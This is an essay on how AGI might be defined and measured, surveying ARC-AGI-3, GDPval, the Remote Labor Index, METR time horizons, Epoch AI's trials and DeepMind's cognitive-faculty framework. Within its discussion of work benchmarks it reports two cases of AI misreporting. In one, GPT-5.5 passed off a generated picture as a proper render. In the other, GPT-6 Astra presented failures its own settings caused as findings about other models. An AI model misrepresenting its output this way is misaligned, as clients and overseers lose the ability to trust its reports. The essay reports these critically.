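The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The December score comes from a news report by Faisal on the results ARC Prize released on December 4. Faisal also reports scores of 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both models score above 97 percent with their own makers' software. OpenAI had already objected in July that the standard setup held its model back, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

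### Why the early models failed

After the launch, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1 percent. According to The Decoder, the models often identified the right details but did not combine them. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring.

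The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that ls20, in which the player carries a symbol around a map and transforms it to match another, might be the arcade game *Breakout*. Opus completed the first level of ka59 while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. It treated this success as proof, kept clicking on the second level, and never recovered.

People make false analogies too. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while they played, and collected 144 successful runs from 64 of them. In about a quarter of the runs, people compared something in the game with something they knew from elsewhere. One player of bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when nothing happened. So the early models' problem was probably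 failing to abandon bad guesses rather than making them. But the study includes only successful runs, and the people who failed may also have clung to bad guesses.

Liu and colleagues also examined successful runs by newer models with specially designed software. These agents recognized a rule an average of about 24 actions after its effect first appeared, while people needed about 91. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because they were told that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. When people were looking for information, 41 percent of their actions were attempts to see what would happen, without any particular theory in mind, compared with 11 percent for the AI agents.

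### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra kept unusually short and exact notes. In the game s5i5, whose colored parts lengthen and shorten, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In this three-step plan, 8 and 10 stand for the parts' colors and the other numbers for lengths. In another game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen other models invent similar shorthand, but found Astra's more precise. Such notes are very useful in the standard setup, which preserves nothing else.

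ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup that let it write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then added rules for fighting and for the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus had skipped this kind of check in ka59.

The claim that Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and ARC Prize's average of 51.7 percent fewer actions both come from a run with OpenAI's own software, not the standard run. Both also use the April baseline, which is the median person. The baseline at launch was the second-best person, whom Astra would probably beat on fewer levels, though probably still on many, since it needed only about half as many actions as the median.

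ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded, and it admits that this was wrong. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found similar efficiency in an agent called SARBLOH, which in one run on the public games cleared 143 of 183 levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66 percent of those. Its overall score was only 59.4 percent, and much of the loss must come from the 40 levels it never cleared.

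The paper's title attributes the failures to perception rather than planning, whereas ARC Prize meant the games to test reasoning. As evidence that perception was not the obstacle, ARC Prize notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of the game tr87 by itself but 97.1 percent with software that researchers had designed for such games. No strategy would have helped if Opus could not read the grid. This is convincing for tr87, but Opus scored zero on bp35 with or without the software, so perception might still have been the problem there.

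A count of actions also does not include cost. Astra's standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### The open competition

ARC Prize's 2026 competition had a separate contest for the games. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

Tufa Labs had also won a trial contest in 2025 with 12.58 percent, using a very different method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a program that learned which clicks changed the screen and then tried them repeatedly, completing 18 levels in about 256,000 actions. ARC Prize concluded that some of the trial games were too easy to beat by chance. For the full benchmark, it required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some exceptions for first levels.

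By June 2026 the team had switched to a small language model that plays by writing and running code. The team told ARC Prize that its hand-built tools made the model play worse. Frieder describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard with one graphics card. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and programs worth reusing.

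These scores are not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7 percent because the contestants designed their systems for this kind of game. ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the developers', so it excludes such systems from its official leaderboard. Chollet made the same objection to Deep Blue, but it has less force against an entry that improved when its developers removed their own tools.

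### A sound method or a moving target?

The technical report says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". Critics could object that AI can never succeed if ARC Prize releases a harder test each time.

One good reason to replace the tests, however, is that old ones leak into training data. When ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some grids of numbers, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colors for those numbers, but the instructions didn't mention ARC or colors. ARC Prize infers that the model was trained on a lot of ARC material. A high score on the old puzzles may therefore reflect practice as well as intelligence.

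ARC Prize can also replace a test without changing its definition of AGI, which is still the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person can. A system that beats one test but fails another that ordinary people can pass has never met this definition, and the first test didn't detect the weakness.

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that AI is far from AGI. ARC Prize designed the benchmark around abilities it thought AI still lacked, so low scores were to be expected at the start. In April, when the best score was around half a percent, ARC Prize announced: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The scores supported that conclusion, but by September, anyone who had taken them to mean that AI had hardly begun to learn as people do would have been badly surprised.

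How long each test lasts may be more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, until o3, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two. ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months before ARC Prize wrote that Astra "clears this bar", at least with OpenAI's software. The comparison is rough because the standards of success differ, but it suggests that tasks easy for people and hard for AI are getting more difficult to find. Chollet's own sign of AGI is that nobody can find any such tasks.

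The planned ARC-AGI-4 could change what the series measures, because it will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", according to Faisal. The earlier tests were fair because ARC Prize checked that members of the public could pass them. If most people can't invent what the new test requires, a low score will no longer show that AI falls short of ordinary human ability. AI is already ahead of nearly everyone at some kinds of invention. ARC Prize's December announcement mentioned a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician produced with Claude.

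A fair test of invention would need tasks on which ordinary people come up with something new in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues suggest a game that might work, in which players build a machine to sort and transport objects. Players would know how each part behaves, but would have to decide which parts to build and experiment to find out what they do together.

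## Definitions based on the work a system can do

The best argument for defining AGI by work is that people care about what a system can do, and mental abilities matter only as a means to that. A company deciding whether to hand its bookkeeping to GPT-6 Astra wants to know whether the books will be right, and it will learn very little about that from Astra's score on unfamiliar games. If a system kept accurate books for years despite a terrible working memory, nobody would have much reason to fix it.

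A definition based on work also doesn't need a theory of the mind. Burnell and colleagues divide the mind differently from Hendrycks and colleagues, and either list may omit something important. A system can do a real job only if it has the abilities the job requires and can combine them, so testers don't have to list those abilities. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* similarly criticizes research benchmarks because they often test isolated skills and so give "limited insight into the trajectory of actual automation". And if AGI puts millions of people out of work, it will be because it can do their jobs, whatever its cognitive profile.

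### OpenAI's definition

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every part of this definition is open to interpretation.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that only helps someone do their job. Software that lets one lawyer do the work of three is very useful, but the lawyer is still doing the work. The charter doesn't specify how much supervision is acceptable. Requiring none would be too strict, since new employees also get instructions and corrections. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, instead uses the even vaguer term "automated systems".

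"Outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker or the best one, and the charter does not address cost. The LEAP forecasters' definition sets the standard at the top tenth of specialists and limits the cost to five times that of a human.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the choice changes how much each occupation counts. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 people in writing jobs at around $70,000, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Software engineering therefore counts for about five times as much as writing by headcount and about nine times as much by wages. "Economically valuable" also seems to exclude unpaid work, so a system would get no credit for being able to look after a child as well as a parent does.

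According to The Decoder, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a version of this definition and added the condition that the systems generate maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. Under an April 2026 amendment, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether it has reached AGI.

### Expert judges and GDPval

No benchmark covers "most economically valuable work", but OpenAI's GDPval comes fairly close in spirit. Hundreds of experts helped build it, using realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Experts compare the AI system's work with a professional's. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals by February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them.

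Epoch AI found that AI's effects on the economy were still muted, although we would expect large effects if parity on GDPval meant that AI could do most jobs. It attributes this gap to the kind of tasks that benchmarks use. Testers want to run a benchmark quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with a clear end, whereas real work is full of unclear requests and missing information. This explanation is plausible, but companies also take time to reorganize around a new technology, so muted effects alone don't prove that the benchmark is misleading.

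An AI can also reach parity while making mistakes that would probably cause an employee to be fired. If experts prefer its report in 55 cases out of 100, it wins the comparison even if ten of its other 45 reports contain an error that would lose a client.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to the choice of occupations. They think fields shouldn't be selected by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks don't justify paying for the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. It leaves out government and real estate. In November GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they considered it bad at software engineering.

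GDPx is a sensible way to compare the best models, but it is further from OpenAI's definition than GDPval is. A system could lead in all 11 fields and still be unable to do most paid work.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete entire freelance projects. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety developed it with the company Scale AI. Scale AI explains that they chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a clear brief and a price. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. The projects came from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are about 25 hours and $600,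 so a few of the projects must be very large.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark in which human evaluators compare an AI's work on a project with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. When the benchmark was introduced, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5 percent.

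The newest results are from July 2026, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5 at 16.1 percent. Several stronger models have come out since, so the current top score is probably higher.

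Some of the increase may be due to a better setup. The July systems had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor when needed. A second AI agent criticized each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.

The evaluators' examples show the remaining gap better than the percentages do. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings, but on a closer look the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was malformed.

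This kind of fake is also hard for automated graders to catch. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 percent for human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 percent. To catch the bathroom fake, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and current AI is weak at operating 3D software. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress. But checking a claim that AI has reached professional quality requires human judges, which is slow and expensive.

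### The length of task a system can complete

The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*: the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. The idea resembles item response theory, with the time a person needs taking the place of the question's difficulty. In a simple version, a system with a time horizon of *h* has this chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*:

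1 / (1 + t/h)

If the horizon is four hours, the system completes half of all four-hour tasks, 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. We therefore can't leave it alone for four hours and trust the result. On this curve, the system has a 99 percent chance of success only on tasks of under two and a half minutes. Real systems may have steeper or flatter curves, but a horizon based on 50 percent success will always sound more impressive than one based on the reliability an employer would want.

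In February 2026, Epoch AI expected the horizon to reach about one working day by the end of the year. It estimated that the horizon was roughly quadrupling each year. METR's main figures apply best to well-defined software tasks. For tasks in which a system has to look at a screen and click on things, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter (as little as three minutes instead of five hours), though it was growing at about the same rate.

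The measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That seems to hold for programming, but it does not hold on the Remote Labor Index, where the systems' success rates did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety points out that current models can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Each project length had few successes (GPT-5.5 had only about 15 in total), but a strong downward trend would probably still have been visible. A one-day horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a system can do a day's work as an architect.

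### Epoch AI's tests on its own jobs

Epoch AI has also tried a more direct approach, giving AI systems the work of its own staff. In February its researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. He also forecast when it would succeed.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even odds of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for a complex economic model | a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | late 2027 |
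| Write an article about a set of forecasts | stiff and inaccurate, even after about 40 comments from Ho | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | most of the text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | mid-2028 |

Copying an article is the dullest of these tasks and would be the easiest for most people. At one point the system's cursor hovered over the "publish" button, and a click would have sent the garbled copy to more than ten thousand subscribers.

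In October, Epoch AI ran a larger test with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

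The graders used the standards they would apply to a colleague, broken down into a list of requirements. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements.

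The models did best at clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 studied many examples but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Astra made a more worrying mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

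In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had just reported a record for Fable 5.2 on that index.

These tests are convincing evidence that the best models can't yet replace Epoch's staff. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because Epoch is one small research organization and its work may be unusually hard to automate. The standard in October may also have been stricter than the one its employees face in practice. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments from colleagues when he writes, whereas the models had one attempt and no help. It would be useful to know how often an employee's first draft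 meets every requirement.

Other users have reached quite different conclusions about the same models. After a long trial of GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Both verdicts could be right, because Epoch also found the leading models strongest at programming. But early evidence from another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), suggested that AI can't take over AI research itself, so engineering and research may be very different jobs for a machine.

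### Do weak abilities explain failures at work?

DeepMind treats these tests as complements to its own. Burnell and colleagues cite both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as examples of the trials on real work that should accompany cognitive tests, which are meant to explain failures. A client who rejects the bathroom design knows that it is bad, but the developer needs a more specific test to find out whether the system misread the floor plan, lost track of the measurements or never checked its work.

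But this division of labor works only if cognitive weaknesses cause failures at work. DeepMind has not yet shown that they do, and the evidence from work so far is at best suggestive.

The most interesting evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety added a second AI agent as a critic. The center had noticed that its working agents were too optimistic about their output and rarely looked at it critically, which in DeepMind's terms is a weakness in metacognition. Adding the critic improved the results, as we would expect if poor self-monitoring had been causing some of the failures. But the critic also led the system to spend more time and money on each project, which might have helped anyway, and the center gives no figure for the improvement.

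Epoch's examples also fit the framework in hindsight. Astra treated a fault in its own experiment as a fact about the models it was testing, which looks like poor metacognition or poor reasoning about causes. But we can blame almost any mistake on some faculty after it has happened. A convincing study would measure the faculties first, predict which jobs each system will fail, and then check the predictions.

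Such a study would be hard to do with today's leading systems because they tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, as Prunty and colleagues found. If every system that plans badly also has poor attention, we can't tell from their failures which of the two matters. An experimenter could avoid this problem by changing one ability at a time, for example by taking away a system's notes and seeing which projects it does worse on.

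A low overall score is even harder to interpret. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues pointed out that GPT-5 had an AGI score of 57 percent but completed only 1.7 percent of the freelance projects. Its zero for long-term memory storage may not explain the failures, because a freelance project with all its files provided may not require remembering anything from last week. The types of failure don't show which faculty was lacking either. The same reader noted that about 46 percent of the failures on the index were below professional quality, and another 36 percent were incomplete or in the wrong form.

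Some failures at work probably have nothing to do with the ten faculties. GPT-5.5 had trouble making the bathroom model, which a cognitive test might have predicted, but it also passed off a generated picture as a proper render. An honest contractor with the same limited skills would have told the client that the model wasn't finished. This kind of honesty is a propensity, so DeepMind's profile would not record it.

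### Changing jobs, physical jobs and narrow machines

OpenAI's definition is hard to apply because work changes as AI spreads. If AI learns to translate any document for almost nothing, customers will stop paying much for translation, and it will become a smaller part of all economically valuable work. If the same happens to one task after another, the work that still pays well will mostly be work that AI can't do. AI could then keep improving for decades without ever outperforming people at "most" economically valuable work.

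Ho describes a small version of this at Epoch. If AI gets better than the staff at preparing podcast questions, the hard part of the job becomes asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. He thinks this shift can go surprisingly far, and that people who reduce a job to one task will expect automation too early. Epoch's test has already shifted in the same way, since Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try, which made the remaining set harder on average.

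We could fix the list of jobs at a particular date, such as 2018, when OpenAI published its charter. This would keep the standard from changing, and I see no better solution for a forecast that somebody has to score. But an old list gets less relevant each year. Most people worked on farms in 1800, so self-driving farm machines might count as AGI by a list from that year.

The charter makes no exception for physical jobs such as plumbing, nursing or construction, so a system without a body might fail however intelligent it is. Most people who use definitions of this kind therefore exclude physical work. LEAP does so, and METR notes in a survey of definitions that DeepMind's 2023 levels compare systems with people at non-physical tasks. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that people can do remotely. Excluding physical work is reasonable if AGI is about the mind, but it changes the claim,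 because a system that outperforms people at most remote work may be a long way from outperforming them at most work.

I think the hardest objection to answer is that a collection of narrow machines could meet the definition. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", in the plural, so a company could build one program for tax returns, another for floor plans and so on, until together they covered more than half the economy, even if none of them could learn a new job. Chollet would attribute the intelligence to the engineers. The reported profit condition was even weaker in this respect because a single narrow product could in principle earn $100 billion.

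Unlike a thousand narrow programs, one general system could take on jobs that nobody had thought of when its developers built it. This difference wouldn't matter if we cared only about unemployment, because workers who lose their jobs to the narrow programs are no better off than if they had lost them to the general system.

A better reply is that narrow programs would probably fail in practice, because ordinary jobs keep producing problems that no developer planned for. A bookkeeper may have to deal with a flooded archive one week and a new tax the next. Success across most real jobs is therefore good evidence of general ability, if the tests include such surprises. A fixed set of 240 projects contains a limited number of them, and developers can eventually prepare for them all. Testers would have to keep adding new kinds of work and give the systems no more preparation than a new employee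 gets.

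## How the proposal was received, and doubts about measuring AGI at all

DeepMind's framework lists ten cognitive faculties, but half of them had few good tests, so in March 2026 DeepMind asked the public to write some. The contest ran from March 17 to April 16 on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. Burnell and colleagues chose the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The two best entries for each faculty would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each.

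It makes sense to ask outsiders for tests. Nicholas Kang and Michael Aaron of Kaggle argued in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (2026), a talk they gave while the contest was open, that too few people write the tests that AI developers try to do well on, and that developers can't improve what nobody measures. Kang's example was a Kaggle user in Turkey who has worked as a wastewater engineer for 20 years. People in his country had died in accidents after someone ignored the safety rules, so he wrote a benchmark that an AI company would probably never have thought of, to find out whether AI could help prevent such accidents.

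But an open contest fits badly with DeepMind's own protocol, which calls for private questions. Kang said the results of Kaggle's contests would be open source. Contestants can get around this by publishing, instead of a fixed set of questions, a program that generates new ones. Even then, companies could practice on the same type of problem, much as NVARC did with artificial ARC puzzles.

### What the contestants built

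Turn Bench, which won a prize in the executive functions track, is a set of simple turn-based games. One of its two designers explains them in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Midway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to give up a plan that was going well. In one game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, but also wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

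The battle games are a simplified version of Pokémon. Each side has three creatures, and the player has to find out which ones do well against which. Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, found the best match-up on its third turn but then rechecked the bad ones. It settled on a creature around turn 13, after the rules had reversed, and then didn't explore at all.

These games are a sensible way to test whether a system can change its plans, because the rules are easy and a player who understands them perfectly can still lose. People also sometimes stick with a bad plan because they have already invested in it. Five people tried the battle games and found them easy, but that is too few to place a model in the range of human scores.

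*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry in the same track, which tests planning by asking models to assign employees to shifts. Ordinary optimization software can find the best schedule, so a model's schedule is scored from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail. The problems grow from 105 to 3,360 slots.

| Model | Small problems | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
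| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

The models' ranking depends on problem size. Opus is last of these four on small and medium problems but second on large ones, so a tester who used only one size could draw the wrong conclusion about which model plans better. Because the benchmark's problems start easy and get harder, it shows roughly where each model begins to fail, which is what Prunty and colleagues wanted from a test.

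It measures the models against a perfect schedule, so it doesn't show how they compare with people. Few people could fill 3,360 slots sensibly without software, so Gemini's 53.8 on the large problems might be higher than nearly everyone's score in a human sample. If so, this apparent weakness would count as a strength on DeepMind's chart.

Contestants also disagreed about how to test metacognition. One option is to ask a model how confident it is. *Prajna-Bench*, an entry in the metacognition track, gave seven models 100 questions each and recorded how often they claimed complete confidence. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to 27 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A high rate could be justified, since a model might be right every time it is certain. No model scored above 0.58 on the benchmark's overall scale.

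The Turn Bench designer doubted that such reports mean much, because a model could learn to state sensible confidence levels without ever acting on them. He or she considered using bets instead. Suppose a model wins $10 for a right answer, loses $40 for a wrong one, and can decline to answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected winnings from answering are:

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

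This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. A model that chooses to answer is acting as if it were more than 80 percent sure, so if only 60 percent of such answers are right, it is overconfident, whatever confidence it reports. The method assumes that the model tries to maximize its expected winnings of imaginary money, regardless of risk. A cautious model would decline bets with positive expected winnings, and would look less confident than it is.

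So even one part of one faculty has two reasonable tests that could give different results, and DeepMind has not yet explained how it would combine them.

### The prizes and a complaint about them

The contest ended in some embarrassment, at least according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a site that promotes software tools. It reports that the results came out on June 1 and that one grand prize went to the company Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a benchmark that tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty. Another $25,000 winner drew complaints on the forum Hacker News that AI had obviously written it.

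The piece doesn't identify that entry or describe any fault in its questions, so the complaint is hard to assess. The benchmark might still be useful if AI wrote the description but the questions were good, though if nobody had checked the questions, the prize would be a bad sign for a project that depends on well-made tests. The piece also suggests that AI was evaluating AI, but gives no evidence that AI chose the winners. Kang had said in his talk that AI is not very good at judging creativity and that much of this work still requires human experts.

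Neither DeepMind nor anyone else appears to have used the winning benchmarks to draw a cognitive profile. The models contestants tested in the spring, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also out of date. Newer models do far better on ARC-AGI-3, so they may well have stopped making the mistakes Turn Bench revealed.

DeepMind has since started another contest. Oran Kelly, who had announced the first one with Burnell, introduced it on November 24 in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026). It runs for three weeks and offers $50,000 to people who find tasks that the leading models still fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This contest is much easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a model got a simple question wrong, whereas deciding whether a game measures executive functions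 takes an expert, and experts may disagree. The results should help find weaknesses, but a collection of failures does not measure the ten faculties.

### Few people discussed the ten faculties

There seems to have been little serious public comment on the framework. The most substantial response so far is the set of profiles by Prunty and colleagues. They accept that a profile of abilities is worth having, but they chose their own capabilities, which suggests that the framework's list of ten has not become a standard.

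The announcement prompted a long discussion on Hacker News on March 18 and 19, but many comments were about whether language models are AGI rather than how to find out. Two users, for example, gave opinions that didn't depend on anything in DeepMind's paper. One, pocketarc, thought it good to have benchmarks to structure such arguments, but denied that language models were on the way to AGI. The other, SkyPuncher, thought the core mechanism of AGI already existed and only needed tying together.

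One argument in the thread does bear on the list. Pocketarc claimed that a caveman from 200,000 years ago was as intelligent as we are, despite having no technology or knowledge. Other users questioned whether that was true, and whether anyone can separate knowledge from intelligence. The caveman is a good test case for the framework even if we don't know how intelligent he was. He would do badly on the part of memory that covers facts about the world, and he wouldn't qualify for the human baseline, which requires an upper secondary education. DeepMind's chart would therefore show a serious weakness in someone who might have been able to learn everything we know.

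Chollet would not mark the caveman down for lacking modern knowledge, because he wants to measure learning separately from what a system already knows. Burnell and colleagues include knowledge because they want to know how well a system will cope in the modern world, where an adult who had never heard of money or electricity would struggle at first, however quickly he learned. The chart also separates learning from knowledge to some extent, since it plots learning and memory separately.

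The Turn Bench designer raised a more damaging doubt, about whether success on such tests carries over to real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence that tests of human ability predict success in jobs, but there is very little such evidence for language models. The designer concluded that a good test should either closely resemble the real task or give stable results when testers change its wording and setting, and admitted that Turn Bench does neither. This is a serious criticism of the whole approach, especially from a winner, and nobody has yet shown that tests of DeepMind's faculties predict success in real work.

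Even DeepMind's own researchers have since used other definitions and categories, which gives outsiders little reason to adopt the framework or attack it.

### Scores, examiners, categories and thresholds

The easiest criticism of the proposal is that it contains no results. Burnell and colleagues present it as a "starting point" and say that good tests don't exist yet for much of the list. That was a fair answer in March, because a careful plan is better than a careless score, but it is less convincing in December. Burnell and colleagues name useful benchmarks for perception, problem solving and knowledge of the world, so DeepMind could have published a partial profile. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models with imperfect tests, and critics learned a lot about the method by arguing over the numbers.

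Another worry is that an AI company is designing the test for its own models. The company could benefit without cheating: if its models are unusually good at video, it may sincerely believe that video deserves many questions. Burnell and colleagues answer that an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results, which would help with biased questions and make it hard to misreport scores.

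An audit might not be enough, because results depend on the test settings as well as the questions. Kang described a benchmark that Kaggle had published with one AI company. A rival company disliked its own result, reran the test with a feature that suited its model, and published a much higher score. An auditor would therefore have to control how each model takes the test. The contest does little to make the exam independent, since Google owns Kaggle and DeepMind chose the five tracks. So far, though, there is no sign that DeepMind's tests favor Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on Humanity's First Exam, and the scheduling test that put Gemini first came from an outsider.

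The list of ten faculties is also a judgment. Burnell and colleagues drew on a great deal of research, but no experiment produced the number ten, and some of the boundaries could easily be elsewhere. In their appendix, they put selective attention, the ability to focus on what matters for the current goal, under attention, but note that researchers often consider it an executive function. They also spread language over several faculties, with reading a text under perception, the number of languages a system knows under memory, and picking up a new one under learning.

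These choices could change a verdict. Suppose a system is weak at ignoring distractions but good at everything else. If the tasks that test this skill are classed under attention, the low scores might pull attention below the human median. If they are classed under executive functions, good planning scores might offset them. The number of faculties matters too. If DeepMind split each faculty into two and every pair still had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 21 would be above the median on all of them, instead of one in 11.

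Burnell and colleagues say that they were not trying to write the definitive account of cognition and that many debates in cognitive science remain unsettled. They expect to revise the list as AI systems develop abilities that people lack. That is a good defense of the list as a working tool, but a weaker one of any claim that a system that passes all ten items must be generally intelligent, because a different team could have picked twelve and found one the system fails.

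The paper also doesn't specify which of its three profiles, if any, would amount to AGI. Researchers can work without that definition, just as doctors can measure blood pressure without agreeing on exactly where high blood pressure begins. But people at DeepMind still make public judgments about whether AGI is here. In September, when the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, Shane Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

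Legg may well be right, but the March framework can't yet show it. The institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and predicts that today's remaining gaps will close soon. To check either statement, we would need to know which faculties still have gaps and whether a system has to match the median adult or nearly everyone for a gap to count as closed. If DeepMind set that threshold now, before it has results, it would avoid suspicion that it chose one to suit its own model.

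### Would anything happen when AGI arrived?

Some critics doubt that AGI is worth measuring, so better tests would not satisfy them. Most of their arguments are about AGI in general rather than DeepMind's paper, but if correct, they would matter for the paper too.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that there is no level of ability at which AI will suddenly transform the economy. New technology changes the world as people find uses for it, reorganize their work and learn what can go wrong, which takes years. A company's announcement of AGI would therefore give nobody a clear reason to act differently the next day. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose power was obvious as soon as it went off.

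Events since then mostly support them. Brockman's remark in September that OpenAI had reached AGI did not trigger any law or any payment to Microsoft. Epoch AI had found little effect on the economy even after models matched professionals on GDPval.

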